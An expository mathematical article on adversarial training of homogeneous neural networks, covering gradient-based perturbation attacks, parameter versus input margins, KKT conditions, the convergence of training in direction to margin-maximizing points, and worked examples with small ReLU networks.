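# Robust margin maximization by adversarial training of homogeneous deep networks

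## What are adversarial training, homogeneous networks and margins?

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network robust, so that small input changes chosen to cause mistakes do not change its prediction. Unlike ordinary training, it first alters each example in the way that most increases the network's error, within a set limit, and then adjusts the network to get the altered example right. Theorists have worked out where this process ends up if it runs forever on a class of networks called homogeneous. They describe the result in terms of a margin, which is roughly the room a classifier has before it makes a mistake. "Margin" has two meanings here, and a network can have a large margin in one sense and a small one in the other.

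### Adversarial examples and attacks

In binary classification, a network sorts inputs into two classes. It computes a number f(θ; x) from an input vector x and a vector θ of all its parameters, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. The training set consists of n examples xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, each +1 or −1. The product yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is positive exactly when the network classifies example i correctly.

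In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues observed that very small changes to an input can flip a trained network's prediction. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *MMA Training* (2018) gives the example of a picture that a classifier labels a panda before the change and a bucket after it. The attacker may change the input by any δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation radius. The norm is usually the Euclidean norm (ℓ₂) or the largest change to any single coordinate (ℓ∞).

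Adversarial training is then a minimum over parameters of a maximum over perturbations. In the form that Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, give for a general set of allowed changes, here a ball of radius ε, the task is to

minimize over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ)).

The loss ℓ is typically the exponential loss, ℓ(q) = e^(−q), or the logistic loss, ℓ(q) = log(1 + e^(−q)). The whole expression is the robust loss, and the maximization inside it, with θ fixed, is the inner problem. Either choice of ℓ decreases as q increases, so the inner problem is to find the perturbation that makes yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ) as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between finding a perturbation for each example and taking a gradient step on θ, treating the perturbed examples as the data.

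For a linear classifier f(w; x) = w·x the inner problem has a closed-form solution. The worst Euclidean perturbation is δ = −ε y w/‖w‖, which moves the input straight toward the boundary and lowers y f by exactly ε‖w‖. A deep network offers no such formula in general. An attack that solves the inner problem exactly is an exact attack; the attacks that people run on deep networks approximate it with gradients. Write g for the gradient of ℓ(y f(θ; x)) with respect to the input x. The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one normalized step:

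δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every coordinate by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

δ = ε sign(g).

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(δ⁽ᵏ⁾ + α s(g⁽ᵏ⁾)).

Here g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the gradient at x + δ⁽ᵏ⁾, and s is the normalization used in FGM or the sign function used in FGSM. The projection Π maps the result to the nearest point in the ball of radius ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it clips each coordinate to [−ε, ε]. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes the usual version, which starts from a point drawn uniformly at random near the clean input.

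On a linear classifier, FGM and FGSM find the worst perturbation for their respective norms, because the gradient with respect to the input has the same direction everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes from one linear piece to the next, and a step of length ε can cross many pieces. An attack that misses the worst perturbation gives too low a value for the robust loss, so a training run can look robust only because the attack was weak.

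### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous if there is a number L > 0, its order, such that

f(aθ; x) = a^L f(θ; x) for every a > 0, every θ and every x.

The scaling applies to the parameters and leaves the input alone. A two-layer ReLU network shows how this works. Let σ(z) = max(0, z) be the ReLU function and

f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. Multiply every parameter by a. The quantity inside σ becomes a(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), the ReLU lets a positive factor through unchanged, and the outer weight contributes another a. Each term picks up a², so L = 2.

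The network is homogeneous even with the hidden biases bⱼ, but adding a bias c to the output would break homogeneity, because c would grow by a factor a while the other terms grew by a². Biases in deeper hidden layers break it for the same reason. So does a skip connection, which carries a signal h around a block of layers and adds it to the block's output, because that output gains powers of a that h does not. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, therefore counts a feedforward ReLU network, with or without convolutional layers, as homogeneous if it has no skip connections and no biases beyond the first hidden layer. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, note that fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU or LeakyReLU activations are homogeneous if they have no biases, and that L then equals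 the number of layers.

That excludes many of the networks people train, especially residual networks. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, partly address this with a weaker condition called near-homogeneity. It requires the departure from exact scaling to grow more slowly than the output as the parameters grow. Many networks with residual connections or other activation functions meet this condition, but the paper's theorems are about ordinary training, not adversarial training.

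In a homogeneous network, f(aθ; x) and f(θ; x) have the same sign because a^L is positive, so θ and aθ give every input the same label. The labels therefore depend only on the direction θ/‖θ‖. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, point out that robustness also depends only on the direction, because the same perturbations fool any two networks that label every input alike.

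The length of θ still affects the loss. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling θ up raises every yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) and lowers the exponential loss, which never reaches zero. Training therefore has no finite θ at which to stop. Theorists usually study training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in which θ moves continuously with velocity −∇(loss). They can hope to prove convergence only in direction, meaning that θ/‖θ‖ approaches a limit while ‖θ‖ grows without bound.

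### Parameter margin and input margin

The raw number yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) is a poor yardstick for a homogeneous network, because anyone can inflate it by scaling θ. The parameter margin removes the effect of scale:

parameter margin = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L.

Lyu and Li call this ratio the normalized margin and use the Euclidean norm of θ, as we do here unless stated otherwise. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin for a general norm. The robust parameter margin is the same ratio with each training example replaced by its worst perturbation within radius ε.

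The input margin is instead measured in input space, as the distance from an example to the nearest input that the network labels differently. It matters for adversarial examples because an attacker whose perturbations are smaller than this margin cannot flip the label.

For a linear classifier w·x that classifies every example correctly, the smallest input margin, in Euclidean distance, and the parameter margin both equal the minimum of yᵢ w·xᵢ/‖w‖. In a two-layer network, these margins can differ. The table compares three networks of the form v₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂x + b₂) on two one-dimensional training examples, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1.

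| Network | v | w | b | ‖θ‖² | Parameter margin | Smallest input margin | Robust parameter margin at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | (2, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | 8.5 | 0.118 | 1 | 0.059 |
| C | (1, −1.5) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 7.25 | 0.276 | 0.8 | 0.103 |

Networks A and B compute the same function, f(x) = x, so they have identical input margins. B's parameter margin is less than half of A's only because B splits the weight unevenly between its layers. Network C has the largest parameter margin of the three, with outputs of 2 and −3 on the two examples. But its output changes sign at x = 0.2, so the positive example is only 0.8 from the decision boundary, compared with 1 for A. Ranking the networks by parameter margin would therefore put C first, even though an attack of radius 0.9 can make C misclassify the positive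 example and cannot do the same to A. At ε = 0.5, A has a larger robust parameter margin than C.

The parameter margin does give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A two-layer ReLU network's output changes by at most ‖v‖·‖W‖ per unit of Euclidean distance in the input, where W contains the hidden weights, and that product never exceeds ‖θ‖²/2. An attacker must therefore move the input by at least twice the parameter margin to bring the output down to zero. Lyu and Li give the general bound, which is the parameter margin divided by a suitable Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the output can change). The bound can be loose. For network A it guarantees a distance of 0.5 when the true distance is 1, and a larger guaranteed distance does not necessarily mean a larger actual one.

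### The standard problem and the robust problem

Maximizing the parameter margin has an equivalent form that is easier to handle. The standard problem is to

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li's argument for the equivalence starts with a direction in which the network classifies every training point correctly. For some θ in that direction, let q be the smallest value of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) over the training points. The scaled vector aθ meets the constraints exactly when a^L q ≥ 1, so the shortest vector in this direction that meets them has a = q^(−1/L). Its objective value is ½γ^(−2/L), where γ is the parameter margin. This value falls as γ grows, so the same direction is best for both problems. In the example, the objective value is ½ · 4 = 2 for A and about 1.81 for C.

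The robust problem imposes each constraint on the whole ball around the example:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

There are infinitely many constraints, but only the worst δ for each example matters, so they reduce to n constraints on the minimum of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) over the ball. This minimum also scales as a^L, so the same argument shows that solving the robust problem maximizes the robust parameter margin. A solution exists only if some network with the given architecture can classify all the balls correctly. In the two-point example, no network can do this once ε reaches 1, because the intervals around the two examples then touch.

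### KKT points

For networks with more than one layer neither problem is convex, and gradient methods come with no general promise of finding the minimum. The theorems promise a KKT point instead, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. The KKT conditions extend the method of Lagrange multipliers from equality constraints to inequalities. For the standard problem, θ is a KKT point if there are multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ that satisfy, together with θ,

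- feasibility: yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i;
- stationarity: θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ hᵢ, where hᵢ is the gradient of f(θ; xᵢ) with respect to θ;
- nonnegative multipliers: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i;
- complementary slackness: λᵢ (yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for every i.

Complementary slackness means that an example can have a positive multiplier only if its constraint is tight, that is, if the network exactly meets the threshold on that example. Stationarity then makes θ a weighted sum of gradients from tight examples alone. To first order, any tiny step that shortens θ violates at least one tight constraint.

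ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist, and at those points hᵢ may be any element of the Clarke subdifferential. This set consists of the limits of gradients at nearby differentiable points as those points approach the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For the ReLU function at zero, the nearby slopes are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval from 0 to 1. The velocity of gradient flow on a ReLU network is likewise minus some element of the Clarke subdifferential of the loss.

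The two-point example has a KKT point that one can check by hand, with v = (0.841, −0.841), w = (0.595, −0.595) and b = (0.595, 0.595), rounded to three places. Both constraints are tight. At x = 1 the gradient of f with respect to (v₁, w₁, b₁) is (1.189, 0.841, 0.841), and a multiplier of 0.707 scales it to (0.841, 0.595, 0.595), which are the first neuron's parameters. The other example gives the second neuron's parameters in the same way. The first neuron is exactly at its kink at x = −1, and the check works because the subdifferential there includes the slope 0. Network A also satisfies both constraints, but it fails stationarity because its first outer weight requires λ₁ = 1 while its zero bias requires λ₁ = 0.

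The robust problem replaces yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) everywhere with its minimum over the ball around xᵢ. The stationarity condition then uses gradients at the worst perturbed examples. Taking the minimum adds kinks where two perturbations tie for worst, and the Clarke subdifferential covers those too.

A KKT point is not necessarily an optimum. Lyu and Li note that the KKT conditions are sufficient for a global minimum of the standard problem for linear classifiers, but according to Vardi, they do not guarantee even a local minimum for deep homogeneous networks. Similarly, a point where a function's gradient is zero may be a minimum or a saddle point.

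Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, state that adversarial training of homogeneous networks with FGM, FGSM or PGD perturbations converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem of maximizing the margin on adversarial examples. With an exact attack, this would be the robust parameter margin. They read the result as a theoretical justification for the belief that adversarial training improves robustness. However, ordinary training also converges in direction to KKT points of the standard margin problem, and Vardi and colleagues proved that on some datasets every such point is a network that small perturbations fool, even though robust networks exist for the same data. It is therefore unclear how much robustness a KKT point of the robust problem guarantees, if adversarial training does reach one.

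## Why does ordinary gradient training converge to a KKT point of a margin problem?

If one linear classifier labels every training example correctly, many others usually do too, and scaling up the weights of any of them drives the logistic loss to zero. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient flow nevertheless converges to the direction with the largest margin. The loss contains no term for the margin, so this preference, called an implicit bias, must come from how gradient training changes the weights. Lyu and Li extended the result from linear classifiers to homogeneous networks, showing that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem, which may not be its maximum.

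### The theorem and its assumptions

Write qᵢ = yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) for the signed output on example i. Let S = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) be the exponential loss, summed over the examples instead of averaged. For gradient flow, Lyu and Li assume the following:

- For each fixed input, f is locally Lipschitz in θ, which means that its rate of change is bounded near any given θ.
- f obeys a chain rule. Along a training path θ(t), at almost every time, the output changes at the rate h·θ′, where θ′ is the velocity of θ and h is any element of the Clarke subdifferential.
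- f is homogeneous of some order L > 0.
- The loss is exponential. An appendix extends the proof to a family of losses that includes the logistic loss.
- At some time t₀, the loss S is below 1.

The chain rule matters only at kinks, where the Clarke subdifferential contains many vectors. The rule requires every one of these vectors to give the same rate of change of the output along the path. Almost every network in use meets this condition, including those with ReLU activations.

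The last assumption guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly, because a misclassified example would contribute at least e⁰ = 1 to the loss. For the logistic loss, the threshold is log 2 by the same reasoning. The assumption is slightly stronger than correct classification, since a network can have every label right and still have S above 1 if its outputs are small. The theorem does not show that training reaches this point. Lyu and Li cite separate results that gradient descent fits the training data if the network is wide enough.

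The theorem shows that, from t₀ on, the loss tends to zero, the norm of θ tends to infinity, and every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ lies in the direction of a KKT point of the standard problem. A limit point is a direction that the path comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. A path that circles forever has many limit points, so this theorem alone does not establish convergence in direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that, under one further assumption, θ/‖θ‖ does converge to a single limit.

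As Vardi notes, the conclusions hold for every starting point from which training reaches the threshold, although different starting points may lead to different KKT points. Lyu and Li prove a version for gradient descent with small finite steps, but only for networks that are twice continuously differentiable in θ, which excludes ReLU networks.

### Euler's identity

The proof relies throughout on a fact about homogeneous functions. Differentiate both sides of f(aθ; x) = a^L f(θ; x) with respect to a and set a = 1. The result is Euler's identity,

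θ·h = L f(θ; x),

where h is the gradient of f with respect to θ, or any element of the Clarke subdifferential at a kink. The inner product of the parameters with the gradient therefore depends only on the output, whatever the architecture.

Under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the velocity of the parameters is

θ′ = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ,

with hᵢ the gradient on example i. Let r = ‖θ‖. Taking the inner product with θ and applying Euler's identity gives the rate at which the norm grows:

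r r′ = θ·θ′ = L N, where N = Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) qᵢ.

After t₀ every qᵢ is positive, so N is positive and the norm increases at all times.

### The smoothed margin

One might hope to show that the parameter margin, γ = minᵢ qᵢ / r^L, rises throughout training. It need not, and Lyu and Li remark that one can easily find examples in which it falls for a while. The exponential loss depends on all the examples, whereas the minimum depends only on the worst one, so a step that lowers the loss can still hurt the worst example. Lyu and Li therefore replace the minimum with a quantity computed from the loss itself:

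γ̃ = log(1/S) / r^L.

The numerator is minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a standard smooth stand-in for a minimum. If q_min is the smallest qᵢ, then S lies between e^(−q_min) and n e^(−q_min). Taking logarithms gives

γ − (log n)/r^L ≤ γ̃ ≤ γ.

The two margins thus differ by at most (log n)/r^L, which vanishes as the norm grows.

The smoothed margin never decreases after t₀. To see why, split the velocity θ′ into a radial part, which points along θ and has length r′, and a tangential part of length τ, which changes the direction of θ. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to its squared speed, so −S′ = (r′)² + τ². The logarithm of the smoothed margin is log log(1/S) − L log r, and its rate of change is

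((r′)² + τ²) / (S log(1/S)) − L r′/r.

No single term e^(−qᵢ) exceeds the sum S, so every qᵢ is at least log(1/S), and hence N ≥ S log(1/S). Putting N in the denominator can only make the first fraction smaller. The radial term then becomes (r′)²/N, which equals L r′/r because r′ = LN/r, and it cancels the term being subtracted. What remains is

d/dt log γ̃ ≥ τ²/N ≥ 0.

Thus, growth in the parameter norm alone cannot reduce the smoothed margin, and any change of direction strictly increases it. The cancellation depends on homogeneity, because Euler's identity for homogeneous functions relates the radial speed to the outputs.

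### Why the norm grows to infinity

A quantity that never decreases also gives control over the loss. The loss falls at least as fast as the radial motion alone would lower it, so −S′ ≥ L²N²/r². Since γ̃ stays above its value at t₀, the norm r can be at most (log(1/S)/γ̃(t₀))^(1/L). Substituting this bound together with N ≥ S log(1/S) yields

−S′ ≥ L² γ̃(t₀)^(2/L) S² (log(1/S))^(2−2/L).

If S stayed above a positive constant, the right-hand side would also stay above a positive constant, and the loss would eventually become negative. A sum of exponentials cannot be negative, so S tends to zero. The outputs are bounded on any bounded set of parameters, so the loss can approach zero only if the parameter norm grows without limit.

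Lyu and Li show that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)), while the norm grows only like (log t)^(1/L). A network can therefore classify its training data correctly for a very long time before its parameters are large enough for the limiting behaviour to appear. In one experiment, Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and increased the step size as the loss fell. After 9,000 passes through the data, the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent.

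### Alignment of the parameters with the gradient

At a KKT point, θ is a weighted sum of the gradients on the training examples. The velocity θ′ is also such a sum. To reach a KKT point, it would therefore be enough for θ and θ′ to point in the same direction. The monotonicity proof bounds the angle between them.

Call that angle φ. Its tangent is τ/r′, and substituting N = r r′/L into the last inequality for the smoothed margin turns it into

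d(log γ̃) ≥ L tan²φ · d(log r).

The smoothed margin cannot exceed the largest parameter margin that any direction attains, so log γ̃ can rise by only a finite amount during training. But log r goes to infinity, so if φ stayed above some fixed positive angle from some time on, the right-hand side would add up to infinity. The angle must therefore come arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late times. This argument does not rule out the parameters briefly turning away from the gradient and back again.

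### Where the multipliers come from

When the angle is exactly zero, θ is a positive multiple of θ′, and so

θ = c Σᵢ e^(−qᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ for some c > 0.

This is the stationarity condition of the standard problem, with multipliers λᵢ that are proportional to e^(−qᵢ) and therefore positive. Each multiplier is, up to a common factor, the weight that the exponential loss gives to an example. Training increasingly concentrates this weight on the examples with the smallest outputs.

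Suppose two examples have qᵢ/r^L equal to 1 and 1.1. When r^L = 10, the outputs are 10 and 11, and the second example has e^(−1), or about 37 percent, of the weight of the first. When r^L = 100, the outputs are 100 and 110, and the second example has only e^(−10), or about 0.005 percent, of the weight of the first. The fraction falls because it depends on the difference between the outputs, which grows tenfold even though their ratio stays the same. As r^L goes to infinity, the fraction goes to zero, as complementary slackness requires. The logistic loss behaves the same way because its slope is close to −e^(−q) when q is large.

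At any finite time, the KKT conditions hold only approximately. Rescaling θ so that the smallest output is exactly 1 makes it feasible for the standard problem. Lyu and Li call the rescaled θ an (ε, δ)-KKT point if it differs from the weighted sum of gradients by at most ε in norm and each product λᵢ(qᵢ − 1) is at most δ. Along the training path, the stationarity error ε is a constant times √(1 − cos φ), which shrinks with the angle, and the complementary slackness error δ is a constant divided by log(1/S), which shrinks with the loss.

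### Passing to the limit

It remains to show that every limit point is an exact KKT point, not only those the path approaches while the angle is small. For any limit direction, there are arbitrarily late times at which θ/‖θ‖ is close to it. Lyu and Li show that if log r then grows by a small amount η, the direction turns by at most a constant times η. Starting late enough also makes the remaining growth of log γ̃ smaller than L η³, so the average of tan²φ over this stretch is at most η². At some moment in the stretch, the angle is therefore no larger than about η, and the parameters are both close to the limit direction and close to satisfying the KKT conditions.

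Repeating this as η goes to zero gives a sequence of approximate KKT points that converges to the limit direction, suitably scaled, with errors that vanish. The limit of such a sequence may not be an exact KKT point, because the multipliers can grow without bound. A theorem of Dutta and colleagues guarantees that it is one if the problem satisfies the Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, which requires a direction in which every tight constraint becomes slack to first order. The direction θ meets this requirement because, by Euler's identity, moving along it raises the output on each tight example at the positive rate L.

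Gradient flow also passes through an (ε, δ)-KKT point in finite time, before log r exceeds a quantity of order log(1/δ) + 1/ε². Since log t is of order r^L, the resulting bound on training time is doubly exponential in 1/ε². This is only an upper bound, and a particular training run may reach such a point much sooner.

Lyu and Li also derive a corollary: the limit direction has the largest margin of any direction for a linear classifier whose features are the gradients hᵢ, fixed at their values at the limit. In the network itself, the gradients change with θ, so the corollary does not imply that the limit maximizes the network's own parameter margin.

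### A single direction

The argument so far allows the direction of θ to wander forever without converging. The smoothed margin's total growth is finite, but it bounds only the sum of the squared changes in direction, not the sum of the changes. For example, steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares but an infinite total length. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, based on the "Mexican hat" function from optimization theory, on which gradient flow keeps moving the direction of the parameters around a circle.

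Ji and Telgarsky exclude such cases by assuming that the network is definable in an o-minimal structure. An o-minimal structure is a collection of subsets of the spaces ℝᵏ. It contains every set that polynomial equations describe and is closed under finite unions, intersections, complements, products and projections. Crucially, its subsets of the real line must be finite unions of points and open intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the collection. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because it is zero at infinitely many isolated points. Definable functions cannot oscillate endlessly, and the spiral in the counterexample depends on such oscillation.

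The definability assumption excludes few networks in practice. Polynomials and maxima are definable, and Wilkie proved in 1996 that some o-minimal structure also contains the exponential function. Sums, products and compositions of definable functions are definable, so linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers all satisfy the assumption, as do the exponential and logistic losses. Skip connections are definable too, but the theorem does not cover residual networks because they are not homogeneous.

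Under this assumption, and with the loss below the same threshold as before, Ji and Telgarsky prove that the curve traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. A curve of finite length must settle on a single limit. Their proof compares the length of the curve with the growth of the smoothed margin. Let a be the limit of γ̃. They show that there is an increasing function Ψ, with Ψ(0) = 0, and a constant c such that at late times

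d(length)/dt ≤ −c · d/dt Ψ(a − γ̃).

Integrating from a late time t₁ shows that the remaining length is at most c Ψ(a − γ̃(t₁)), which is finite. Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequalities supply such a Ψ. They prevent the margin gained per unit of length from shrinking too quickly as the margin approaches its limit. Earlier versions for parameters going to infinity excluded either ReLU layers or the exponential function, so Ji and Telgarsky had to prove new ones.

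When the direction of the weights converges to a single limit, the ratio qᵢ/r^L also converges for every training example. Ji and Telgarsky tracked these ratios while training two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. One was a version of AlexNet without biases, which is homogeneous of order 5, and the other was an unmodified DenseNet, which is not homogeneous. The ratios settled down in both runs. The theorem covers neither run, because both used stochastic gradient descent instead of gradient flow.

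Ji and Telgarsky also strengthen the alignment result. If the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to θ are locally Lipschitz, the angle between θ and −∇S tends to zero as training continues. Networks with squared ReLU activations meet this condition, but ordinary ReLU networks do not. For ordinary ReLU networks, the proof shows that θ converges to a single direction, but not that it stays aligned with −∇S.

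### A network with two neurons

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study an example small enough to work through by hand. The network is

f(θ; x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊,

where [z]₊ denotes the ReLU function. The training points are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. This is the dataset from the earlier table, but the output weights are now fixed at 1 and −1. Training adjusts only θ = (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂), so the order is L = 1.

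The candidate is θ* = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). At x = 1 the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. At x = −1 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so the output is −1. Both constraints are therefore tight, so both multipliers may be positive. For stationarity, the signed gradients yᵢhᵢ are

- at x = 1: (1, 1, 0, 0);
- at x = −1: (0, 0, −1, 1).

Each neuron is at its kink on the training point with the opposite label. The Clarke subdifferential permits a slope of 0 there, and choosing it gives the zeros. With both multipliers equal to 0.5, the weighted sum is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which equals θ*. All the KKT conditions hold. Between the two training points, the network computes (0.5x + 0.5) − (−0.5x + 0.5) = x, so the decision boundary is at 0 and both input margins equal 1, the largest possible value.

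No other KKT point exists. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this by checking the possible positions of the kinks. For example, if w₁ is positive and the first neuron's kink lies strictly between the two points, that neuron is active only at x = 1. Stationarity then makes w₁ and b₁ both equal to the multiplier of that example, which puts the kink at −1 and contradicts the assumption. The other positions are ruled out in similar ways or because they misclassify a point. By the convergence theorem, gradient flow must therefore converge in direction to θ* whenever its loss falls below the threshold. Smorodinsky and colleagues average the loss, so their condition is that it falls below 0.5, which is equivalent to S < 1.

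Gradient flow on the averaged loss can also be solved explicitly from (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (2, 0, −1, 0), where each neuron is active on only one training point. The output on the positive example is q₊ = w₁ + b₁, and it grows at the rate e^(−q₊), so q₊ = log(t + e²). The signed output on the negative example is q₋ = b₂ − w₂ = log(t + e). The differences w₁ − b₁ = 2 and w₂ + b₂ = −1 stay constant. These four equations determine every entry in the table.

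| Time t | q₋ | q₊ | Share of loss weight on x = −1 | Smoothed margin | Parameter margin | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 73% | 0.307 | 0.447 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.86 | 58% | 0.637 | 0.812 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.92 | 50% | 0.877 | 0.974 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 13.82 | 50% | 0.944 | 0.994 | 0.033 |

The example with the smaller output starts with most of the weight, so its output grows faster until the two outputs are equal. The weights then become equal too, matching the two equal multipliers at θ*. Both margins rise toward 1, the parameter margin of θ*.

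The decision boundary, by contrast, starts at 0, the best possible position, moves to 0.082 by time 10, and then drifts back. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the rate of this return is only 1/ln t for gradient descent. Between times 0 and 10, the parameter margin nearly doubles while the smallest input margin falls from 1 to about 0.92.

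## How does the convergence theorem extend to adversarial training?

The convergence proof for ordinary training requires the signed outputs qᵢ to be homogeneous and locally Lipschitz in θ and to satisfy the chain rule along the training path. Adversarial training replaces each qᵢ with the signed output on a perturbed example. The proof carries over if the perturbed outputs keep these properties and if training follows their gradients. Both conditions depend on how the perturbation changes when θ changes.

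### The theorem of Lyu and Zhu

Lyu and Zhu (ICLR 2022) proved convergence to a KKT point of the adversarial margin problem. Their theorem covers gradient flow on nonlinear homogeneous networks, with FGM, FGSM or PGD perturbations in the ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ norm and no explicit penalty on parameter size. It doesn't require linearly separable data, though the paper's separate result on deep linear networks does.

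*Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) extends the result to another class of networks and describes the original setting more narrowly, as fully connected multi-homogeneous networks with the exponential loss. Its own version relies on scale-invariant perturbations, meaning that θ and aθ produce the same perturbation for every a > 0.

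Multi-homogeneity is a stronger form of homogeneity in which the output scales separately with each layer's weights. For example, doubling the weights of any one layer of a ReLU network without biases doubles the output. Lyu and Li suggest dividing the margin of such a network by the product of the layers' norms, each raised to its own order, instead of by ‖θ‖^L. Networks A and B in the earlier table, which compute the same function, then both have a margin of 0.5. Lyu and Li prove that a smoothed version of this margin also never decreases once the loss is small enough.

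Lyu and Zhu returned to the subject in a 2025 paper. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, list both papers among analyses restricted to step sizes that are exponentially small in the dimension. They also cite the 2025 paper as assuming robust linear separability, meaning that some linear classifier correctly labels every allowed perturbation of every training example. The 2022 theorem for nonlinear networks concerns gradient flow, so it needs no step-size restriction, and it does not assume linear separability.

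### Rescaling the parameters leaves the perturbation unchanged

The attacks work with the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. Let k(θ; x) be the gradient of the output f(θ; x) with respect to x. Since f(aθ; x) = a^L f(θ; x) holds at every input, differentiating both sides in x gives

k(aθ; x) = a^L k(θ; x).

By the chain rule, g(θ; x) = ℓ′(q) y k(θ; x), where q = y f(θ; x) and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss. Replacing θ with aθ therefore gives

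g(aθ; x) = c g(θ; x), with c = a^L ℓ′(a^L q)/ℓ′(q).

The slope of the exponential or logistic loss is negative everywhere, so the ratio of the two slopes is positive, and so is c. For the exponential loss, c = a^L e^(−(a^L − 1)q), which can be extremely small when a is large. The size of c affects neither FGM, where c cancels in g/‖g‖, nor FGSM, which uses only the signs of g's coordinates.

For PGD, the proof is by induction over the steps, which *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* writes out for ℓ₂-PGD. Suppose the runs for θ and aθ have reached the same perturbation δ⁽ᵏ⁾. Both then evaluate the gradient at the same input, and the two gradients differ only by a positive factor, which may vary from step to step. Normalizing the gradients or taking their signs removes this factor, so both runs take the same step and the projection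 returns the same δ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. Both runs must begin at the same point, so if PGD has a random start, the perturbations match for each fixed random draw.

Now let δ(θ) be the perturbation that one of these attacks produces, and let p(θ) = y f(θ; x + δ(θ)) be the signed output on the perturbed example. Then

p(aθ) = y f(aθ; x + δ(aθ)) = y f(aθ; x + δ(θ)) = a^L p(θ).

The first step follows from the definition, the second from the scale invariance of the attack, and the third from the homogeneity of the network at the fixed input x + δ(θ), so the perturbed output is homogeneous of the same order L. FGM divides by zero when the input gradient is zero, but setting δ = 0 in that case preserves the result because the gradient at aθ is also zero.

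An attack whose steps are proportional to the raw gradient lacks this property. One such attack uses the perturbation δ = g = −w e^(−w) on the classifier f(w; x) = wx, with the exponential loss and one example x = 1 with label +1.

| w | Perturbation δ | Perturbed output | Perturbed output divided by w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.368 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 2 | −0.271 | 1.459 | 0.729 |
| 10 | −0.0005 | 9.995 | 1.000 |

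For a homogeneous function of order 1, the last column would be constant. Here it rises toward the value for the clean example, because the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. Over a long training run, this attack's perturbations shrink too, and the network ends up training on almost unperturbed data. FGM code that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero has the same flaw in principle, once ‖g‖ falls below that constant.

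### The exact attack

For an exact attack, one can derive the convergence theorem from the results of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, although neither paper states it. Define the worst-case output on example i as

mᵢ(θ) = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ).

The ball is closed and bounded and f is continuous in x, so the minimum exists. With the exponential loss, the robust loss summed over the examples is Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ). This is the loss from the earlier proof with mᵢ in place of qᵢ, so we still need to check that mᵢ has the properties the proof requires.

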